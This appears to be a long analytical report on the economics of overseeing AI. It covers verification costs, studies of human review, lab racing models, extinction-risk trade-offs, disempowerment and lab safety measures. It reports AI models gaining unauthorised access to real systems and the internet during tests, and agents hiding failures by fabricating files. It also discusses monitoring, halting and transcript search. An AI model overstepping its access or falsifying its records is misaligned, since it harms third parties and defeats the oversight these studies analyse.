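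Alignment differs from oversight. An aligned agent aims at what people want, so it would pay the right invoices even if nobody watched, while a misaligned one might pay them only because an accountant checks. Legal liability also differs from oversight, because it determines who pays for harm afterwards. A company can be liable for a payment that none of its staff had a chance to stop.

What an overseer can see and do depends on where they stand.

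| Overseer | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| User | The agent's work on one job | Reject the result, redo it or stop the agent |
| Firm that uses the agent | Records of all its staff's jobs | Limit the agent's access, add a second check, change supplier |
| Developer | Training, tests and use across many customers | Retrain, restrict or withdraw the model |
| State | Incidents and test results that companies report | Set rules, investigate, ban a use |

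Users may all miss a fault that affects one job in 10,000, even if it is obvious to the developer. Yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) finds that users currently bear almost all of the burden of oversight. Developers tell them to double-check results but give them few tools to do so. Laws such as the EU's AI Act list what overseers of high-risk systems must be able to do, including interpreting and overriding the system, but barely address whether people can do these things for every decision.

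### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a firm produces 480 items a day and has ten reviewers who each spend ten minutes on an item. In an eight-hour day, they can check everything. If AI raises output to 4,800 items a day, they can check only a tenth of it. To cover everything again, the firm would have to hire 90 more reviewers or cut the time per item to one minute.

The firm may not need to check everything. A check is worthwhile if

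error rate × loss per error × chance of detection > cost of the check

In a second illustration, 2 percent of items contain an error, each error costs the firm 5,000 dollars, and a reviewer finds and fixes 80 percent of errors. Checking an item then saves 0.02 × 5,000 × 0.8 = 80 dollars on average, so the firm should check if each check costs 60 dollars.

Better AI can lead a firm to stop checking its output, and total losses from errors can rise even though the error rate falls. Suppose a firm produces 1,000 items a month and checks each one at a cost of 60 dollars. The checks catch 16 of the 20 errors, and the other 4 cost the firm 20,000 dollars. A new model then halves the error rate and produces 10,000 items a month. Checking an item now saves only 40 dollars on average, so the firm stops checking, and 100 errors cost it 500,000 dollars. The combined cost of errors and checks falls from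 80 to 50 dollars per item, but total losses from errors are 25 times as high.

The rule is hard to apply to rare disasters, since few firms can estimate the chance of something that has never happened to them. The rule also counts only the losses the firm itself bears, which may be a small part of the total. A firm that stops checking altogether no longer knows its error rate, so firms should keep checking a random sample, even if the average check costs more than it saves.

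AI systems with nearly equal accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. Reaching 76 percent reliability required people to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. This may be because some systems give better signs of when they are likely to be wrong, so reviewers can focus on the doubtful cases.

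### The measurability gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around the cost of checking. They argue that growth will come to depend on how much of AI's work people can verify, because intelligence itself will no longer be scarce. In the simplest version of the model, each task has two costs:

cost to automate = *i*/*K*

cost to verify = *w* × *t*/*S*

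Here *i* is how hard the task is to automate, *K* is computing power combined with the knowledge that AI can draw on, *w* is the verifier's wage, *t* is how long a mistake takes to show, and *S* is the verifier's experience. Doubling *K* halves the cost of automating every task but does not change the cost of verifying it. The cost of verifying varies widely between tasks. A programmer learns almost at once that code will not run, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment.

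Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than the wage. They can afford to verify the work when verification costs less than *B*, the most they would pay for the check (80 dollars in the earlier illustration). These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. The numbers are illustrative and assume an economy with 100 tasks.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
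| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: 35 tasks | Runaway risk zone: 25 tasks |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: 15 tasks | Pure tacit zone: 25 tasks |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. In the table it is 60 − 50, or 10 percentage points. This understates the danger, because 25 of the 100 tasks are cheap for AI to do but too expensive to check. The formula in effect subtracts the 15 tasks in the artisan zone from those 25, although they don't make the 25 any safer. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use the gap as a rough gauge. If AI became cheap enough to do all 100 tasks, 50 of them would be in the runaway risk zone.

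Many firms intend to keep a "human in the loop", a person who approves or corrects what AI does. Catalini and colleagues think that this arrangement is unstable, partly because people learn to judge work by doing it. If AI does the routine work, fewer juniors gain the experience they would need as reviewers. In the model, experience eventually settles at

*S* = (routine work + simulated practice)/*d*

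where *d* is the rate at which experience goes out of date. If practice falls by half, experience eventually falls by half too, and the cost of verifying doubles. The 60-dollar check would then cost 120 dollars, more than the 80 dollars it saves. Simulations could replace some of the lost practice, as they do for pilots. But a task that people can simulate perfectly is also one that AI can learn.

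Experts add to the pressure whenever they correct an AI system, because their corrections become training data that helps it work without them. An expert who refused would achieve little, because a competitor could sell the same knowledge. Firms profit immediately from unverified work, but its faults may take years to appear. Catalini told Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, that this hidden risk is like a debt that will eventually come due. He gave the 2010 stock market "flash crash" as an example of automated systems failing in ways that people did not fully understand.

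Catalini and colleagues do not calibrate their model to data, and they take wages and checking budgets as given, so the model can explain how the gap could widen but not how large it is or how fast it is growing. Their formula for the cost of verification is also debatable because it multiplies an expert's wage by the whole time before a mistake shows. Investors, for example, are not paid a full salary to wait for one result. Catalini and colleagues reply that the verifier remains responsible for the outcome throughout, but that makes the cost a financial risk, which insurers can spread, rather than a use of scarce working time.

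Evidence on the loss of junior experience is also incomplete. Employment of young Americans in AI-exposed occupations has fallen, but the Danish comparison of workplaces did not link a similar fall to chatbot use. Neither study measured whether juniors who still have jobs are learning less.

### How well people supervise agents

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. In the checking illustration, reviewers catch 80 percent of errors, but experiments suggest that the true figure can be much lower.

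In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two others, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

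Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent. At that rate, the 60-dollar check would save only 39 dollars. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the cases where they missed a defect, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not reveal the problem. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although fixing the code may account for part of the difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, but these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

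An obvious failure seems to make people more careful only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Feedback may have a more lasting effect. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent, though they also had more practice by then.

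Showing people more of what an agent did may not be enough for them to catch its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

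Participants in the second study judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised 39 percent of wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when given a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough, because each summary came with different tasks. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

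For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list into a new interface and compared it with the original. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the original. Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

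Professionals sometimes take shortcuts deliberately. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits before an agent starts, plan the work with it, watch it run and review the result. They find it hard to review code they did not write, and one of their shortcuts is to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Under the checking rule, relying on tests can be sensible, but only if they catch the errors that matter, and the hidden defects in the programming experiment had all passed the automatic check.

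In a paper that appeared in August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues blame careless approvals on the way developers design agents. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. After many routine requests, people approve without reading. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator has for the rare moment when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may treat approvals as evidence of good work and train new models on them, which would teach agents to produce whatever tired reviewers approve.

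Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, often in many steps, while its supervisor tries to keep up. They recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, take turns reviewing, and regularly do the underlying task without AI. Managers can also plant known errors to measure how many reviewers catch. If reviewers find 20 out of 50, the firm can use a detection rate of 40 percent in the checking rule. Mitchell and colleagues accept that such monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance.

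Their argument about attention is better supported than their claim that supervising AI weakens people's skills. They base the claim about skills mostly on research into older kinds of automation, self-reports and early studies of other uses of AI. In the programming experiment, frequent users of agents were no worse than others at finding defects, although such a small study could easily miss a gradual decline.

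### Review under strain at Anthropic

Anthropic's engineers have far more code to check than they did two years ago. The Next Web reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its production software. In the second quarter, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If reading a day's code took 20 minutes in 2024, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, a third of an eight-hour day. Engineers who cannot spare that time can read only part of the code closely and must leave the rest to tests or other AI systems.

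The amount of code can grow faster than the amount of useful work. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that output had risen about fourfold. If the eightfold figure for code and the fourfold figure for output are both right, each unit of output came with twice as much code to check. Neither figure measures whether more mistakes are getting through.

Anthropic had a different problem in its cybersecurity tests, where the people in charge relied on a false assumption. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, and the company disclosed a fourth case in September. Anthropic explained in its assessment of the incidents that month that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but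 a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The models also ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

A supervisor who did not know that the network was real could have watched every step of these tests and approved it, since the assignment was to break into a simulated company. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers knew that the model, Claude Mythos 5, had real internet access because they had deliberately provided it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model still took actions on the internet that they had not authorised.

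The incidents were also hard to find afterwards because there were so many transcripts to search. Anthropic used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that this search missed one of the four known cases. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. At one minute per transcript, people would have needed about 4,000 working years to read them all, so AI was the only practical way to search. But since the first search missed a case, the wider one may have too. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

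### Using AI to check AI

The main reply to these worries is that AI can do the checking too. This reply is most convincing where a check does not depend on anyone's opinion. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks proof assistants as the strongest check. These programs test every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules, so people can accept a proof they could not follow themselves. Software tests and laboratory measurements come next, and one model's opinion of another's work is near the bottom. In a 2023 chemistry project, for example, GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones in its own work. Newer models are much better at this, but a model's opinion still lacks the guarantee a proof assistant gives.

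Even in computing research, where checks are comparatively easy, developers often leave out what a checker would need. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83 percent came with published code, but only 38 percent came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

Where no firm test exists, AI can still help by choosing what people check. In the earlier example of ten reviewers and 4,800 items a day, an error rate of 2 percent would mean 96 items with errors. If the reviewers check a random tenth of all items, they would see about 10 of the errors and fix 8. If an AI screens everything and picks out 480 items that include 80 percent of the errors, the same reviewers would see 77 errors and fix 61, about eight times as many.

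About 19 errors remain among the 4,320 items that no person looks at. The firm would struggle to find out whether the AI had missed more than that. A random sample of 100 of those items would contain no errors 64 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one error, the sample would need about 670 items, more than the whole team can check in a day.

A second AI checker helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If each of two checkers misses 20 percent of errors, the share that both miss is

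0.2² + *c* × 0.2 × 0.8

where *c* is the correlation between their misses. The share is 4 percent if the misses are unrelated, 12 percent if *c* is 0.5, and 20 percent if *c* is 1, in which case the second checker adds nothing. Catalini and colleagues expect a high correlation because AI systems often have similar designs and training data. They build a large penalty for this into their model but do not measure it.

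Adding an AI checker cannot by itself let more errors through. The harm that Catalini and colleagues predict arises when firms drop human checks because AI has approved the work. This is a realistic concern because the new interface in the web-browsing study raised people's confidence much more clearly than their accuracy.

A firm that relies on AI checkers has to trust that they catch the errors that matter and do not share the blind spots of the systems they check. It can plant errors to see whether the checkers find them, and it can use models from different developers to reduce shared blind spots. It also has to trust the records the checkers read. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, sometimes by fabricating files, so a checker needs logs that the agent cannot alter.

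People would still have to make sure the checker applies the right standard. A proof assistant can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician has to decide whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Similarly, an AI monitor that had also accepted the premise of Anthropic's tests, that the company was simulated, would have had no reason to report a break-in.

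## Why competing firms and states may supply too little oversight

A firm can follow the checking rule and still check too little, because it counts only the losses it bears itself. Suppose a check costs 60 dollars and prevents an expected loss of 80 dollars. A firm that bears the whole loss gains 20 dollars by checking. If nine tenths of the loss falls on other people, the check saves the firm only 8 dollars, so it skips the check and society is 20 dollars worse off. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

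Liability law can correct this by making the firm pay for the damage it causes. In the example, the firm would check if it bore at least three quarters of the loss (60/80). Courts and insurers can often make a firm bear that much for ordinary mistakes, but not for very large accidents, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A firm worth 10 billion dollars that causes a trillion dollars of damage can pay for at most 1 percent of it.

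States face the same problem. A country that slows its own AI companies bears the full loss of output, and perhaps of military strength, while every other country shares the benefit of lower global risk.

### Racing

Competition adds a second reason to be careless. Suppose two AI laboratories each expect a profit of 100 if both are cautious. If only one lab races, it takes 30 of its rival's profit. Racing also risks a disaster that would hurt both labs equally. This risk comes from the most advanced system, so the risk is the same whether one lab races or both do. The table gives one lab's expected profit.

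| Expected loss to each lab if anyone races | This lab's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Caution | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | Race | 110 | 80 |
| 50 | Caution | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | Race | 80 | 50 |

When the expected loss is 20, each lab earns more by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and earn 80 each. Both would prefer a common limit, under which each would earn 100, but a lab that adopted the limit alone would earn 50. When the expected loss is 50, each lab prefers caution if it trusts the other to be cautious too, and otherwise races.

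In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find both cases in a fuller model. They open with a discussion at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In the model, if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop before the risk gets too high. If they find out slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. But faster detection does not always help, because it also means each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

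Firms can also hide their progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume development. In the model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms keep new systems secret until release, because a firm that breaks the truce can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference a common limit could make. In its model, three labs develop AI from the point where it automates software engineering for AI to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under the common rule that is best for the three labs together, it takes 69 months and the chance is 6 percent.

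The difference comes from how much a month's delay must reduce risk before a lab will wait. Under the common rule, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the accumulated risk by at least 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving profits later. A racing lab counts only a third of the risk it creates, so its threshold triples to 0.75 points. The prospect of losing the market to a rival adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3. If a month's delay removed 3 points of risk, the labs would therefore gain if they all waited, but no lab would choose to wait on its own.

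These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate the real danger. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of competition so that the model reproduces the assumed speed. The common rule also does not account for customers, who would have to wait years longer for better AI. If the labs could delay by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

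Safety rules that don't limit the speed of AI development may achieve less than they appear to. In late September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to raise the share of computing it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The chance would fall further if the labs did not respond by racing faster.

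O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, blame the pursuit of economic growth itself. They argue that competition, profit and speed pull AI development away from safety, and they propose managing AI as a commons and capping the resources it uses. Their account of firms' incentives is consistent with the models of racing, but two countries that stopped pursuing growth could still race each other for military reasons.

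### How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

Labs and states that agreed to a common limit would still have to decide how strict to make it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the main example, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the gains. It should continue as long as

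yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of average consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about 250,000 dollars, or roughly six times average consumption of 40,000 dollars. The left side is 1 percent × 6, or 6 percent, which is less than 10 percent, so society should start using the AI. As people get richer, they value an extra year of life more relative to extra consumption, and society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

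How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The value of a year of life then rises with the natural logarithm of consumption, so raising it from 6 to 10 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 percent a year this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67 percent, so society would accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

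Now suppose each doubling of consumption adds only half as much to well-being as the one before. In this example, well-being can never rise more than a sixth above today's level, however rich people become. If *c* is consumption relative to today's, the value of a year of life is now 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent higher. Society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk.

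The answer is just as sensitive to the risk. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, the left side would start at 12 percent and society should never use the AI, even if consumption kept its value well. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

AI that raised growth this much might also cure diseases. Jones therefore considers a second version, in which society faces the whole extinction risk once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking.

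| Each doubling of consumption adds | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives of 200 years | Infinite consumption, lives of 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the lower two rows, doubling people's lifespans justifies far more risk than infinite consumption does. Consumption can raise well-being only up to the ceiling, but a second century of life is worth about as much as the first. It can therefore be worth accepting a small chance of death for a large chance of living twice as long.

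Many people would reject this reasoning because it treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Jones finds that giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI only raises consumption. If AI also lengthens lives, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because there would be more future people and they would live longer too.

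Jones's model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden's extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* adds a pause for safety research, which is the best choice in some cases. The case for waiting is stronger if the dangers come before the benefits. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that weak links delay AI's benefits but not necessarily its dangers. A criminal could do great harm with an AI that was superhuman only at software, for example by hacking the financial system.

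### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Societies can also pay to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value US agencies typically place on a life, 10 million dollars. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about 85,000 dollars. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

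Jones's main estimate is that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years to reduce the risk that AI causes extinction. Jones assumes that this risk is 1 percent at the end of the decade, that money could eliminate at most half of it, and that spending one year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The recommended spending would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The estimate counts only people alive today. Including one future generation of the same size would raise the figure to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

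Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including an extinction risk from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent.

The best amount to spend is zero when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. Spending is worthwhile if the first dollar saves more than a dollar's worth of expected life. Under the main assumptions, it saves about three dollars' worth. If safety spending were only a fifth as effective, it would save about 60 cents' worth, and the best amount would be zero. So the case for spending several percent of GDP depends on whether researchers could use that much money well, and there is no good evidence on whether they could. The case for spending more than companies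 would choose on their own is stronger, because most of the people at risk are outside the companies.

### Adopting AI slowly, and the costs of delay

Another way to limit the harm is to delay the use of AI in the most sensitive industries. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a technology that may prove harmful after firms have come to depend on it. In its example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence of safety. After 20 such years, the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent.

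In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, half of the industries using the technology cannot give it up once a disaster happens. The industries where it could do the least harm should therefore adopt it first, while the others wait for more evidence. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower in the second case because they assume that more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. If the possible damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

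Firms that bear only part of the damage from a new technology adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. They assume that society learns about harms equally fast no matter how many industries use the technology. If people discover most problems by using AI, they learn less by waiting, and a trial in a few industries would be better than a general delay. The example also requires the new technology's growth rate to stay below 4 percent, so its figure of 40 to 60 years does not apply to an economy growing at 15 percent.

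Delay can also cause deaths that AI would have prevented. If AI could cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, as in Jones's example, a one-year delay would lead to 40 million more deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by half a percentage point to save as many lives.

A lab that delays development to work on safety also makes its customers wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a lab that puts all its computing into safety research before developing AI along its usual path. In one scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If the research achieved nothing, the delay could increase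 the danger, because existing systems would stay in use for longer before development was complete.

Rivals limit how long a country can pause AI development. The AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan uses, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Without an international agreement, the leader could therefore halt development for only about a year before losing its lead, although it could restrict the use of AI in its hospitals or courts for decades.

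### If states and firms no longer need people's work

People could also lose control without any sudden disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and co-authors argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over these roles one by one, people would gradually lose influence, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Competition would speed this up, since a firm or state that kept people in charge just to preserve human control could fall behind.

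In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine expect income from AI to affect governments as oil revenue does, by giving them less reason to educate their people or listen to them. If a government taxes all income at the same rate, the share of its revenue that comes from wages equals the labour share. A general strike would be ruinous for that government if the labour share were 60 percent, but the government could ignore the strike if the share were 5 percent.

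Korinek similarly argues that in the Malthusian age an additional worker was, in purely economic terms, dispensable. Once labour became the scarce input, the average return to labour rose about twentyfold. Mass schooling and votes for workers came in the same era, but the timing alone does not show that labour scarcity caused them.

Resource-rich states provide a partial test. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that becoming more dependent on resources did not generally make a country less democratic. Some oil states may have been autocratic for other reasons.

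Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969. It taxes their profits heavily and saves much of the money in a public fund. Botswana has held regular elections since independence in 1966, although diamonds soon became its main export. Voters can evidently keep control of income that does not come from their own work, at least if the institutions exist before the money arrives. But the Norwegian state still depends on its people, because most workers have jobs outside the oil industry and their taxes pay for much of its spending.

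Qatar depends much less on its citizens' work, because its income comes mainly from gas and oil and foreigners hold about nine in ten jobs. Its citizens receive free health care and well-paid government jobs but cannot vote out their rulers. They have kept a high standard of living without much political power, which is close to what Trammell and Patel fear for people who live on transfers. Qatar needs its foreign workers' labour, yet they have far fewer rights than its citizens. A state may therefore fail to serve people even when it needs their work. It may also serve people whose work it doesn't need, as democracies do when they spend heavily on pensioners, who still vote.

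These examples weaken the claim that people lose their influence once nobody needs their labour. But the comparison with oil is misleading in one respect, because a government with oil money still needs soldiers, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI that did the work of soldiers, police and officials would remove this check, which every existing state has had. On the available evidence, democratic institutions are the best protection, but they have never had to work in a country whose government did not need its people at all.

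### What AI companies are trying

AI companies have accepted some delay and expense for safety without waiting for a common rule. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, the first time it had paused any development over safety. The company also began to monitor its riskiest work more closely. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of that work, and that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers. On a project that uses $500 million of computing, the monitoring would add about $100 million, which a less careful rival could spend on better models.

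Anthropic did not join the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that had made OpenAI stop. Anthropic may have been right, but outsiders could not easily tell, and a lab that wanted to get ahead of its competitors would have said the same.

OpenAI stopped again from September 20 to October 1, this time halting all training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. The company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes make OpenAI much better able to stop a model, but no better able to notice that something is wrong.

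An eleven-day pause by one company does little to slow a race. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman therefore proposed that all leading labs agree to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that labs would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Altman and Brockman argue that humans could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

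Any such limit needs a measure that rivals can check. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words, so a lower number means better prediction. Labs could agree not to go below a certain value until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

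Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. The objection is serious because a lab could respect the limit and keep racing to build more capable models. However, it applies to using perplexity alone, not to a shared limit based on several measures.

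Fudenberg and Koh cite critics of pacing who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. An agreement among those companies to slow down could do the same, since it resembles a cartel that restricts output. Regulators would need to make sure that such an agreement reduced danger and did not merely keep out competitors.

Labs are also giving outside evaluators access. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential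 information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

Embedded evaluators could ease the problem of hidden progress because they can see a lab's unreleased systems. If rivals trusted their reports, each lab could more easily slow down, knowing that it would soon hear if another sped up. But redactions can remove what rivals need to know, as they did in METR's October assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Embedded evaluators also have less authority behind them than the bank examiners they are compared to, because they work under agreements with the companies they examine rather than for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices.

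## Supporting people when wages shrink

Even if people keep control of AI, many could lose the income they now earn from work. In the extreme scenario for 2030, the economy could afford to compensate them. If GDP without AI would be 100, cognitive workers would earn about 37 of it. With AI, GDP would be 132, but cognitive workers' total pay would fall by 31 percent, to about 26. Making up the difference would take almost 12, or 9 percent of the larger GDP. Korinek and colleagues note that this is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security (public pensions) and Medicare (health insurance for older people) combined. Capital income would rise from 40 to about 73, and a sixth of that new total would cover the workers' loss. Everyone else would still share a gain of about 32.

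Compensation is much harder if AI displaces many people but saves little. Korinek and colleagues also run a variant in which AI spreads and improves as in the substantial scenario, but firms automate 90 percent of its uses, no new tasks appear, displaced workers find jobs slowly and capital is slow to expand. GDP is only 7.2 percent higher than without AI, and the government would have to transfer 84 percent of that gain to cognitive workers to compensate them, though everyone else would still be better off as a group. In the extreme scenario, the transfer is only a little over a third of the gain.

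No government has responded to a new technology with transfers on the scale of 9 percent of GDP. Korinek and colleagues cite the American regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports as evidence that the winners from economic change usually do not compensate the losers unless forced to.

Governments would also struggle to raise the money from wages, their usual source. A 25 percent tax on wages raises 15 in the economy without AI (0.25 × 60). In the extreme scenario it still raises about 15 (0.25 × 0.45 × 132), although the economy is a third larger and displaced workers need another 12. Raising that 12 from wages alone would mean increasing the tax rate to about 45 percent, and cognitive workers would pay part of their own compensation.

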